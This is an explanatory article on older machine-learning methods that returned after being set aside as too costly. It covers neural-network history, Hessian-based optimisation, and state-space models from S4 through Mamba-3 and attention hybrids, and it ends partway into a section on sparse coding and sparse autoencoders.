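# Older methods that returned to machine learning after being set aside as too costly

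## What counts as a revival, and why older methods were dropped

In machine learning, a program acquires a skill by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has dominated the field since about 2012. Earlier researchers drew heavily on control theory, signal processing, statistics and symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Much of what they built fell out of use as deep learning spread, often because it took too much computation to run, but some of it has since come back.

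A revival is the return to competitive use of a method that most of its field had stopped developing. To be competitive, the method must match the leading alternative on a stated measure while using the same resources or fewer. Renewed citation does not count. The candidates include state-space models, which control engineers used to track moving systems; alpha-beta search, the classic way for a chess program to look ahead; and formal verification, the machine-checking of proofs about software. In most cases, researchers kept the method's central idea but changed how a computer calculates it, approximates it or combines it with other methods. Several candidates are hybrids, in which the old method does part of the job and a neural network does the rest.

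### Networks, gradients and transformers

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function φ, whose graph is not a straight line, to the total. Its output is therefore φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the first such unit in 1943 (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). A popular choice of φ is max(0, x), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The weights are the network's parameters, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, compare them to knobs that together set how an input turns into an output.

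Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a measure of its error. It uses the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter showing how much the error would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, usually based on a few examples at a time. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer to the first. The more obvious method, nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network, would take a billion runs for a billion parameters.

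A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector of numbers and compute three more vectors from it, called the query, key and value. For each token, the network compares the query with the token's own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. The computation needed for this operation, called attention, grows with the square of the length of the text. A passage of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million query–key pairs, and one of 20,000 has about 200 million.

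### The Hessian and its size

The gradient gives the slope of the error at the current parameter values, but not how quickly that slope changes as the parameters change. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, provides this. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the slope for parameter *i* changes as parameter *j* changes, so *n* parameters give *n* × *n* entries.

A small example shows why the Hessian is useful. Take an error with two parameters, E = ½(100a² + b²), which is lowest at a = b = 0. The gradient is (100a, b). The step size has to stay below 0.02, because with a larger step *a* overshoots zero and ends up further from it after every update. With a step this small, *b* shrinks by less than 2 per cent per update, so gradient descent needs more than 220 updates to bring *b* down to a hundredth of its starting value. The Hessian here has 100 and 1 on its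 diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which divides the first entry by 100 and the second by 1, and it reaches the minimum in one update. Methods that use curvature like this are called second-order methods.

Decades ago, when networks had hundreds or thousands of parameters, researchers did invert the Hessian, and their programs converged much faster than gradient descent, as Rahimi (2026) notes in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert*. Then networks grew. At four bytes per number, and with the textbook method of inversion, the sizes run like this:

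| Parameters | Gradient | Entries in the Hessian | Memory for the Hessian | Operations to invert it, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 KB | 10⁶ | 4 MB | 10⁹ |
| 1 million | 4 MB | 10¹² | 4 TB | 10¹⁸ |
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 10¹⁸ | 4 million TB | 10²⁷ |

A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about thirty years for the last figure, which covers a single update. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of training algorithms for language models, Ranganath (2026) calls exact storage and inversion "completely infeasible" at a billion parameters, and nobody seriously disputes this.

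But these figures are for writing out the whole matrix. In 1994 Barak Pearlmutter showed how to multiply the Hessian by any chosen vector without forming the matrix, using a small multiple of the compute needed for a gradient. The product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along that vector, and backpropagation through a modified network computes it. Many uses of the Hessian need only this product. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports an estimate of how much curvature lies in different directions for an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, whose full Hessian would have more than 10²² entries. The estimate is coarse (ten iterations, one dataset, passages of 64 tokens), but the table above would suggest that even a coarse one was impossible. Rahimi's own method multiplies a vector by the exact inverse of the Hessian, also without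 storing it, but the compute required still grows with the cube of a layer's size. The method therefore suits networks with many narrow layers, while modern networks tend to have fewer, wide ones.

### Neural networks in and out of favour

Neural networks were among the dropped methods for much of their history. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, demonstrated the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of its limits. The best-known limit concerns "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If the four possible input pairs are drawn as the corners of a square, the true cases sit on one diagonal and the false cases on the other. A single-layer perceptron can only separate cases with a straight line, and no straight line separates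 these. Two layers solve this problem, as the MIT neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio points out in MIT News' *Explained*, but researchers had no efficient way of training two layers until the 1980s.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that the crisis was already well advanced by 1965 or 1966. On his account, the book usually blamed for killing the field only completed its decline. The group at SRI, a Californian research institute, gave up in 1966 when its money ran out. Rosenblatt carried on and wanted larger machines, but his main backer, the Office of Naval Research, worked with sums of forty or fifty thousand dollars. The defence agency ARPA could spend millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. Marshall Yovits, who had handled the Navy's funding, doubted that money would have helped, since the means of building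 such machines did not yet exist.

Backpropagation revived interest in neural networks in the mid-1980s, but interest fell again a decade later. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. These had a rigorous statistical theory and efficient training algorithms, both of which neural networks lacked. LeCun and colleagues also describe a worry that gradient descent would get stuck in poor local minima, settings that no small change improves but that are far from the best. This worry was influential, though it turned out to be mostly unfounded for large networks. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes an AI course at Princeton in autumn 2008 that left a graduate student with the impression that neural networks "had become a backwater". Even so, Jürgen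 Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists a feature-selection contest at the 2003 NIPS conference that an ensemble of neural networks won, at a time when support vector machines dominated many practical applications.

The turn came in 2012, when a deep convolutional network now known as AlexNet almost halved the error rates of the best competing approaches on ImageNet, a set of about a million web images in 1,000 classes. LeCun and colleagues write that mainstream computer vision had largely abandoned convolutional networks until that year's ImageNet competition. Schmidhuber, in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, calls this misleading and points to a traffic-sign contest in 2011, in which such networks made half as many errors as people did. Both accounts come from participants with credit at stake, but they are compatible, since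 a method can win contests while most researchers in the field use other methods.

Neural networks then began to crowd out other methods. *Deep Nets* (2018) remarked that it sometimes seemed hard to publish anything unrelated to them. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the range of topics in AI preprints and found that diversity had stagnated, and that work involving companies was narrower and more influential than academic work. They mention symbolic logic and causal inference among the traditions that the boom had sidelined. Research has since become concentrated within deep learning too, and *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) shows large language models overtaking the long-standing leading topics at three major conferences by 2025. Older topics and methods have lost share but not disappeared.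 At NeurIPS, the largest venue in that study, established topics kept a high absolute number of papers. *From inference to prediction* (2026), which follows machine learning across the sciences, records a decline since 2016 in the *relative* share of logistic and linear regression, but scientists still use both.

### Kinds of cost, and reasons that are not costs

"Too expensive" can mean several things, and better hardware solves only some of them. A method that just needs more computation can become practical as hardware improves. Buchanan and colleagues describe backpropagation as prohibitive on the hardware of the 1980s and 1990s, but practical once graphics processors (GPUs) had become powerful enough. Better hardware is not enough when the computation a method needs grows faster than hardware improves. For example, inverting a Hessian takes a billion times more work for every thousandfold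 increase in parameters, and no chip has kept up with that growth.

Memory is a stricter limit than computing time, because a calculation that does not fit in memory cannot run at all. AdamW, the standard training algorithm for language models, keeps two extra numbers for every parameter, which takes about 8 GB for a billion-parameter model. Ranganath considers even this enough of a burden to justify a whole line of research. Storing the full Hessian for the same model would take half a billion times as much memory.

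Expert labour is another cost. LeCun and colleagues write that for decades, a pattern-recognition system needed careful engineering and considerable knowledge of the subject to design its feature extractor, which turns raw pixels or sound into quantities a simple classifier can use. Faster chips do not speed up that design work. This is part of the case for Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods given more computation tend to outperform methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

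Another factor is how well a method fits the machines people own. A GPU has thousands of simple cores and works best when they all perform the same operation on different numbers. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, most of the cores sit idle, even if the calculation has few steps. Engineers developed GPUs for video games, and neural networks happened to suit them. Klinger and colleagues discuss this kind of luck using Sara Hooker's term, the "hardware lottery".

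Researchers also drop methods because of poor results rather than cost. A single-layer perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", however powerful the machine. Expecting poor results is a weaker reason to drop a method, as the local-minima worry showed, and fashion is weaker still. Poggio jokes that scientific ideas are like strains of flu. People catch one, tire of it and become immune, and some 25 years later a new generation is ready to be infected. Methods do go out of fashion this way, and one that did may have nothing wrong with it. The reasons for dropping a method are usually mixed. Rosenblatt's perceptron had a proven limit, no hardware that would let it scale up and a funding agency that preferred something else, and it is hard to say now which mattered most.

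### Four questions for a claimed revival

To call a method revived, we need to know what it computed, why researchers dropped it, what someone then changed, and what a fair comparison now shows. The return of neural networks illustrates how each of these answers can be wrong.

The first requires computing the exact quantity, because people often keep a method's name while calculating something else. Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian. A program that stores only the Hessian's diagonal, one number per parameter, uses much less information, even if its makers also call it second-order.

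An explanation of why a method was dropped should always specify which researchers dropped it, since "abandoned" usually means that one community stopped using the method while another continued. By the time *Perceptrons* appeared, Bernard Widrow, who had built neural networks in the early 1960s, had spent several years applying his learning rule to antennas and telephone systems, and Olazaran reports that the work was going rather well. Researchers in optimal control knew about backpropagation in the 1960s and 1970s, before anyone trained a multilayer perceptron with it. In the late 1990s, as machine learning researchers were losing interest in neural networks, a document reader built around one was processing over 10 per cent of all the cheques in the United States. In such cases, a revival means that researchers in one field regained interest in a method that had never stopped working.

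The change credited with a revival at the time may not be the one that mattered. Around 2006, a group of researchers revived interest in deep networks by training them one layer at a time on unlabelled data before the main training began. Researchers later found that only small datasets needed this step. AlexNet kept much of the design of LeNet, the digit-reading network of 1989, but it was far larger and ran on GPUs, which had already made training 10 or 20 times faster in speech recognition. It also replaced LeNet's smooth activation function with max(0, x), which Kunihiko Fukushima had introduced in 1969.

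Published claims are weakest on the last question. Ranganath's survey explains why for training algorithms, and most of the explanation applies to other methods too. A method can need fewer training tokens but more wall-clock time because each step is slower, or it can save memory but need more tokens. Almost any rival looks good against a carelessly tuned AdamW, and some gains shrink or vanish when both methods are properly tuned or the model is larger. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning both methods with the same care and reporting time and peak memory alongside quality, preferably at more than one scale.

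## State-space models: from control theory to language models

A state-space model describes a system through its hidden state, a list of numbers that sums up whatever in the past still matters for the future. For a moving aircraft, the state might hold position and velocity. In the linear version, a matrix A carries the old state forward, a matrix B adds the effect of the newest input, and a matrix C reads an output from the state:

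hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ

*A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) showed how to estimate such a state from noisy measurements, and engineers have used the Kalman filter for navigation and tracking ever since. They usually derive A, B and C from the physics of the system. In a neural network, gradient descent sets the matrices, the inputs are vectors that represent tokens, and the state has no physical meaning.

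Control engineers never stopped using state-space models, so the gap in their use was in machine learning. The most similar model in that field was the recurrent neural network, the standard tool for language until transformers replaced it after 2017.

### One model, two calculations

Suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero, with A = 0.9, B = 0.1 and C = 1, and the inputs are 1, 0, 0. The recurrence calculates the states one step at a time. The first state is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the second is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the third is 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081.

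A convolution gives the same outputs by sliding a fixed list of weights, called the kernel, along the input sequence. The weights are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. Here the weights are 0.1 for the newest input, 0.09 for the one before it and 0.081 for the one before that. The third output is therefore 0.1 × 0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.081 × 1 = 0.081, as before. If the third input is 1 instead of 0, the recurrence gives 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.181, and the kernel gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.081 × 1 = 0.181.

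The recurrence suits text generation, where tokens come one at a time and each step needs only the current state. During training, the whole text is available in advance, so the convolution can compute all the outputs in parallel. The fast Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing tool, cuts the work for a sequence of length L from about L² operations to about L log L.

Control theory usually states the model in continuous time, as a rate of change: h′(t) = Ah(t) + Bx(t). Running it on a computer requires a step size Δ and a rule for turning the rate into a discrete update. Euler's rule, the simplest, adds Δ times the rate to the current state. For h′ = −h + x and Δ = 0.1, it gives h + 0.1(−h + x) = 0.9h + 0.1x, which is the example above.

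### Why recurrent networks lost to transformers

A recurrent network applies a nonlinear function φ at every step: hₜ = φ(A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ). Because φ is nonlinear, the steps can't be unrolled into a fixed kernel, so training must process a 10,000-token text in order, leaving most of a GPU's cores idle. A transformer processes all positions at once, and in return its users accepted that the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

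Recurrent networks also had trouble remembering inputs over many steps. In the scalar example, an input's contribution shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, so after 100 steps about 0.003 per cent of it remains. The gradient that links a late error to an early input shrinks at the same rate, so early inputs have almost no influence on training. With a factor of 1.1, the contribution would grow nearly 14,000-fold over the same 100 steps. Gated networks such as the LSTM, which learn when to keep or overwrite their state, eased this problem without removing it.

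Dropping φ restores the convolution, but the decay remains. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) says that the basic linear model performs very poorly in practice and suggests this decay as the reason.

### HiPPO and S4: a matrix designed for memory

A better choice of A came from approximation theory. Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020) treated memory as curve fitting in *HiPPO*. The inputs so far trace out a curve. A state of N numbers cannot store the whole curve, but it can store the N coefficients of the polynomial that fits it best. Each new input changes the best fit slightly. For several ways of weighting the past, they derived exactly how the coefficients should change, and in each case the result was a linear state-space model.

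When all of the past counts equally, the rule is c′(t) = −(1/t)Ac(t) + (1/t)Bf(t), where c holds the coefficients and f is the input. A follows entirely from the mathematics, and its first three rows are (1, 0, 0), (√3, 2, 0) and (√5, √15, 3). If older inputs count less and the state holds only one coefficient, the rule becomes c ← (1 − Δ)c + Δf. Setting Δ = 0.1 gives the earlier scalar example, and letting Δ depend on the input gives a gated recurrent network. The gates that practitioners had found by trial and error are therefore the simplest case of a larger family of rules.

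In a test where a network reads images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, replacing a random A with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy from 60 to 98 per cent. But the layer needed too much computation and memory for general use. Computing its kernel meant multiplying by A once per step, which took about N²L operations. With N = 256 and a sequence of L = 16,384 steps, that is roughly a billion operations for a single input channel. The layer also had to hold N × L numbers in memory.

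The usual shortcut is to change coordinates so that A becomes diagonal, since raising a diagonal matrix to a power only means raising each diagonal entry to that power. Gu and colleagues proved that this fails for the HiPPO matrix. The change of coordinates involves numbers as large as 2 to the power 4N/3, which for N = 256 is more than 10¹⁰², and rounding errors swamp the result. Their model, S4, gets round the obstacle in four steps:

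1. Split A into a "normal" matrix, which a computer can diagonalise safely, and a correction of rank one, meaning the product of a column and a row.
2. Compute the kernel's frequency spectrum instead of the kernel itself. This replaces the long chain of powers of A with a single matrix inverse at each frequency.
3. Account for the rank-one correction with the Woodbury identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix after a small change. What remains is a sum that numerical analysts already knew how to compute quickly and stably.
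4. Apply an inverse Fourier transform to recover the kernel.

The number of operations falls from about N²L to about N + L, apart from logarithmic factors. S4 ran up to 30 times faster than the earlier layer and used up to 400 times less memory. It was also the first model to beat chance on Path-X, a task in which the model reads an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and decides whether a line joins two points. S4 scored 88 per cent. On language it still trailed transformers by 0.8 points of perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.

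The S4 matrix had worked for more than half a year before anyone could show what it computed. HiPPO's derivation divides A by the elapsed time t, but S4 omits that division, so the original proof does not cover it. *How to Train Your HiPPO* (2022) states that the mechanism behind S4's long memory was "actually not known", and then supplies a theory in which the state summarises the past with exponentially decaying weights.

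### Mamba: updates that depend on the input

S4's kernel weights depend on how long ago a token arrived, not on which token it was. Gu and Dao (2023) show this weakness in *Mamba* with a copying task, where the model must reproduce a few tokens scattered among filler. A fixed kernel can pick out those tokens by their distance when the spacing is constant, but not when it is random. This limitation matters little for sound and other smooth signals, but it matters for language, because a name may be relevant hundreds of words later while the words around it are not.

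Mamba addresses this by computing B, C and the step size Δ from the current token. The step size determines how much of the old state is kept. If A is −1, the model keeps a fraction e^(−Δ) of the old state and gives the new token a weight of roughly Δ. When Δ is 0.01, the state keeps 99 per cent of its contents and the new token has little effect. When Δ is 3, the state keeps 5 per cent and the new token dominates. The model can therefore learn to use small steps for filler and large ones for tokens worth storing.

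A kernel that changes at every token rules out the Fourier shortcut for convolution, so Gu and Dao used a parallel scan instead. Each update has the form h → ah + b, and two such updates in a row combine into one of the same form. In the scalar example, the first two steps, h → 0.9h + 0.1 and h → 0.9h, combine into h → 0.81h + 0.09. The next two steps have zero input and combine into h → 0.81h. Combining these two results gives h → 0.6561h + 0.0729, which yields the fourth state, 0.0729, when h starts at zero. Different cores can combine different pairs at the same time, so 16,384 steps need about 14 rounds of combining. This would not work for a recurrent network with the nonlinearity φ, because two nonlinear updates do not combine into another simple one.

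The remaining obstacle was moving data to and from the GPU's main memory. The intermediate states take up many times more room than the inputs and outputs, so copying them would cancel the gain. Mamba's program computes them in the chip's small, fast memory and never writes them out in full to main memory. It ran up to three times faster than the earlier convolution-based methods.

These changes made a state-space model competitive on language. Gu and Dao's 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast. The size comparison used openly released models such as Pythia. Mamba also remained competitive with a stronger transformer recipe modelled on Meta's Llama, but those tests stopped at about a billion parameters.

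### Mamba-2, linear attention and the delta rule

Mamba-2 (2024) simplified A once more. S4 had used a full structured matrix and Mamba a diagonal one. In Mamba-2 a single number per step shrinks the whole state. Unrolling the recurrence then gives each output as a sum over earlier positions s:

yₜ = Σ (Cₜ · Bₛ) × (decay from s to t) × xₛ

This formula is nearly attention, with Cₜ acting as the query, Bₛ as the key and xₛ as the value. It lacks the step that turns the matches into weights summing to one, and it adds a decay factor. With no decay at all, it becomes linear attention, which other researchers had proposed in 2020 as an approximation to attention that needs less computation. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* presents this double description as a unifying view of sequence models. It also lets a program cut the text into chunks, treat each chunk like attention and pass only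 the state from one chunk to the next. Most of the work then consists of matrix multiplications, for which GPUs have dedicated circuits, and *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III* describes the result as faster than Mamba's scan. Training sped up two- to eightfold, according to *Mamba-3 Part 1*, and most developers switched.

Linear attention has its own line of improvements. Its state is a matrix S that works as a lookup table. To store a value v under a key k, the model adds vkᵀ to S, and to read with a query q it computes Sq. The trouble comes when the same key occurs twice. Suppose the table holds 5 under some key of length one and the model then stores 7 under it. A reading now returns 12. The delta rule first checks what the table already returns for the key, and stores only the difference:

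S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

With β = 1 the reading is 7. This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960 for training a network's weights and Widrow later applied to antennas and telephone lines. Here the model applies the rule as it processes its input, with S serving as the weights. Gated DeltaNet, which adds a decay factor to the delta rule, became the main rival to the Mamba models.

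### Mamba-3: three more ideas from control theory

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) designed *Mamba-3* to address a weakness in their own earlier model, Mamba-2. Mamba-2's simplifications made training fast, but the model does too little computation on each token when it generates text. All three main changes in Mamba-3 have counterparts in classical control theory.

They began with the rule that turns continuous time into steps. For h′ = −h + x with Δ = 0.1 and a constant input of 1, the exact solution adds 0.0952 to an empty state in one step. The earlier Mamba models add 0.1. *Mamba-3 Part 2* admits that their formula stitched together two textbook rules without a derivation, and that it stayed because it worked. Mamba-3 uses a version of the trapezoidal rule, which draws on both ends of the interval:

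hₜ = e^(ΔA) hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)Δe^(ΔA) Bₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + λΔ Bₜxₜ

With λ = ½, the rule adds 0.0452 + 0.05 = 0.0952, matching the exact value to four decimal places. But this accuracy holds only while λ stays close to ½, and the language models did better when λ was learned freely for each token. The rule's practical contribution is to blend the current input with the previous one. In a test at 440 million parameters, it lowered perplexity from 16.68 to 16.49. Adding learned constants to B and C, a change with no special link to control theory, then lowered perplexity to 15.72.

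The next change gives the state complex numbers, which let it rotate as well as shrink. Consider parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A pointer that makes a half turn at every 1 and stays still at every 0 solves it for a string of any length. In Mamba-2 the state can only shrink by a factor between 0 and 1, so it cannot flip back and forth. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Mamba-2 scored 0.9 on parity and Mamba-3 scored 100. On arithmetic with brackets, Mamba-3 scored 87.8, but a variant of Gated DeltaNet scored 93.5. S4 had used complex numbers in 2021. They were left out of Mamba because language scores were no worse without them, and Lahoti and colleagues write that Mamba's success led others to drop them too. Mamba-3 restores rotation with little extra computation by applying it to B and C, the way many transformers encode token positions.

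The last change in Mamba-3 puts idle hardware to use. When a model generates text, the GPU spends most of its time moving the state in and out of memory. A Mamba step performs about 2.5 operations for each byte moved, while an Nvidia H100 can perform about 295 in matrix multiplication. Control engineers distinguish systems with one input and one output from those with several, such as an aircraft with many sensors and control surfaces. Mamba-3's multi-input, multi-output form writes four updates into the same state at each step instead of one. This roughly quadruples the arithmetic, but generation takes little longer because the state stays the same size.

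Lahoti and colleagues trained all the models below at 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. The accuracy column shows the average over seven standard language tests. The last column shows the score on FDA, a separate task in which the model must extract stated facts from regulatory documents.

| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy, % | FDA extraction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
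| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7 | 23.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8 | 28.3 |
| Mamba-3, single input | 10.35 | 56.4 | 23.4 |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 10.24 | 57.6 | 29.3 |

Mamba-3 beats Gated DeltaNet by 0.6 points of average accuracy in its basic form and by 1.8 in its multi-input form. The first margin is modest, and at 440 million parameters it was only 0.1. The second is more convincing, but the multi-input model's core computation takes about twice as long in training, even though the model has the same number of parameters and generates text at about the speed of Mamba-2.

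Mamba-3's speed advantage over transformers depends on the length of the text. For a batch of 128 texts, reading 512 tokens and generating 512 more took 4.39 seconds with Mamba-3 and 4.45 seconds with a somewhat smaller Llama model running on well-optimised software. Reading and generating 16,384 tokens each took 141 seconds with Mamba-3 and 977 seconds with Llama. The transformer was faster at reading alone, even at 16,384 tokens.

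### Exact recall and hybrids with attention

The last column of the table shows the main limitation of a fixed-size state. A transformer stores the keys and values of every token it has read, so it can retrieve a serial number from page three. A state-space model has to select what to keep as it reads, before the question arrives. A state with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a fixed number of histories, so a long enough list of serial numbers will exceed its capacity under any update rule. Better rules let the state hold more, as the multi-input form does, but that form still scores half as high as the transformer. On general-knowledge questions, where much of the answer can come from the trained weights, the gap is only about three points.

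Hybrid models consist mostly of state-space or linear-attention layers, with a few ordinary attention layers that can look up exact details. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) compared models of about a billion parameters trained on the same 60 billion tokens. A pure transformer averaged 52.0 per cent on the paper's tests, pure Mamba-2 averaged 52.3, and a hybrid of two attention layers and eleven Mamba-2 layers averaged 53.3. At 8,000 tokens, the transformer's store of keys and values took 256 MB, compared with 13 MB for Mamba-2's state and 43 MB for the hybrid.

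Adding attention to Mamba-2 made a larger difference in summarisation than in the average scores. After further training to summarise government reports, the transformer scored 20.6, Mamba-2 13.1 and the hybrid 19.6, so two attention layers closed most of the gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer. A second design, which runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side within the same layer, scored 20.8 and had the highest average on the general tests, 54.7.

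Bae and colleagues found the best quality with equal numbers of attention and Mamba-2 layers, but they recommend about one attention layer to every five Mamba-2 layers as a better balance of quality and efficiency. Putting attention in the first layer made a hybrid worse than a model built from either layer type alone, and the middle of the network was the best place for it. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters, so the best ratio and placement may differ in models a hundred times larger.

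Hybrids can beat transformers even at recall, though not reliably. In *Mamba-3* (2026), a hybrid with five Mamba-3 layers for each attention layer scored 65.9 on FDA extraction, above the transformer's 58.4. Adding one normalisation step, which rescales a layer's output, raised the hybrid's success rate at finding a planted fact in texts twice as long as its training texts from 36 to 100 per cent. But the same step cut the FDA score to 52.4, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

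Several large models of 2025 and 2026 are hybrids. Bae and colleagues list NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2, IBM's Granite 4.0 and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, which alternate Mamba and attention layers, and Falcon-H1, which runs them side by side. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear use delta-rule layers instead of Mamba. NVIDIA's later Nemotron 3 Super also has Mamba-2 layers, each with a state of about a million numbers, or 2 MB, however long the text. Lahoti and colleagues write that such hybrids match pure transformers at much higher efficiency. The state-space layers process most of the text with less computation, and the attention layers handle exact lookup. Even Mamba-3's developers expect linear layers in language models to be used mostly alongside attention. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish their layer designs, so outsiders cannot tell how widely those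 models use hybrids.

### How much control theory is left

Recent state-space models still use the state equation, the conversion from continuous time to discrete steps, complex numbers to represent oscillation, and the multi-input form. Lahoti and colleagues argue that their three changes follow naturally from the state-space view and are hard to see from linear attention, which is some evidence that the old theory is still a source of new ideas.

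Language models have dropped much of the rest of control theory. Control engineers analyse a fixed linear system by its response to each frequency, but that analysis stopped applying when Mamba let the matrices vary with the input. Mamba-3 uses the trapezoidal rule, but without the condition that makes it accurate. Kalman's own contribution, the filter, is absent. It tracks the uncertainty of its state estimate and corrects the estimate by a gain times the prediction error. In the linear case, that gain depends on the noise statistics and not on the measured values. In Mamba, each token's content determines how strongly it changes the state, and the model keeps no measure of its uncertainty.

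The delta rule is the part of today's linear models that most resembles Kalman's correction, since both update a stored estimate in proportion to its error. It reached language models through neural network research, by way of linear attention. Gated DeltaNet, which is built on the delta rule, comes within 0.6 points of the basic Mamba-3 and beats it at arithmetic, so the state-space view is not the only productive route to this kind of model.

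## Sparse coding: from signal processing to reading the inside of neural networks

Unlike state-space models, which returned as parts of language models, sparse coding returned as a tool for examining them. Sparse coding describes a signal as a combination of a few elements from a large set. It learns this set, called a dictionary, from examples. Engineers have used it to restore damaged images and reconstruct medical scans. Since 2023, researchers have applied a version that needs less computation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to the numbers inside language models, hoping to break those numbers into parts people can understand. They still disagree about how well this works.

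### A few elements from a large dictionary

Some cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to short edges at a particular place and angle. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether this could follow from describing natural scenes accurately with few elements. They wrote each image patch x as approximately Da, where the columns of D are the dictionary elements and the code a lists the weight of each element. They then looked for the D and a that minimise

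E = ‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with many active elements, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Several penalties gave similar results, including the simple S(a) = |a|. After the model was trained on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs, most of its 192 elements were short edges of various sizes and orientations, much like the patterns those brain cells respond to. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, instead produces patterns spread across the whole patch.

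A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the penalty. Let the dictionary contain d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The signal (1.2, 1.6) equals both 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ and 2d₃. With S(a) = |a| and λ = 0.1, the best code that uses only d₁ and d₂ has weights 1.15 and 1.55, and E is 0.275. The best code that uses only d₃ has weight 1.95, and E is 0.1975, so minimising E gives the code that uses only d₃. The penalty also pulls the weight slightly below 2, the value that reproduces the signal exactly.

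*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studies dictionaries that have more elements than the signal has dimensions, the kind that language-model researchers later needed. With three elements in two dimensions, for example, every signal has infinitely many exact codes, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used.

### An optimisation for every input

Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Signal processing therefore relies on approximations. Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993, compares the signal with every element, takes the best match, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what remains. In the example, the three elements have match scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so the algorithm takes d₃ with weight 2 and stops because nothing remains.

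Dictionary learning adds an outer loop. K-SVD, from 2006, alternates between coding all the training signals with the current dictionary and adjusting each element to fit the signals that use it. Every change to the dictionary makes the old codes out of date. Olshausen and Field's experiment required a separate iterative search for each of about 400,000 image presentations, to make 4,000 updates to the dictionary. Costa, Fel and colleagues call this repeated search a key bottleneck in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). One early remedy was LISTA (2010), a network that Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained to imitate the search in a fixed number of steps.

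*Fast Sublinear Sparse Representation using Shallow Tree Matching Pursuit* (2014) cites several systems from 2011 and 2012 that learned image features through layers of sparse coding or matching pursuit. AlexNet's ImageNet result soon turned image recognition towards convolutional networks. These compute features in a fixed series of layers and learn them for the classification task, whereas a sparse code is trained only to reconstruct the image. The amount of computation was therefore probably only part of the reason for the change. Engineers continued to use sparse coding for images and audio outside recognition.

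### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a vector of numbers, its activations. A single number in that vector often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), would explain this. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. In 1,000 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.03, so one active feature barely affects the measurement of another. This works as long as few features are active at once.

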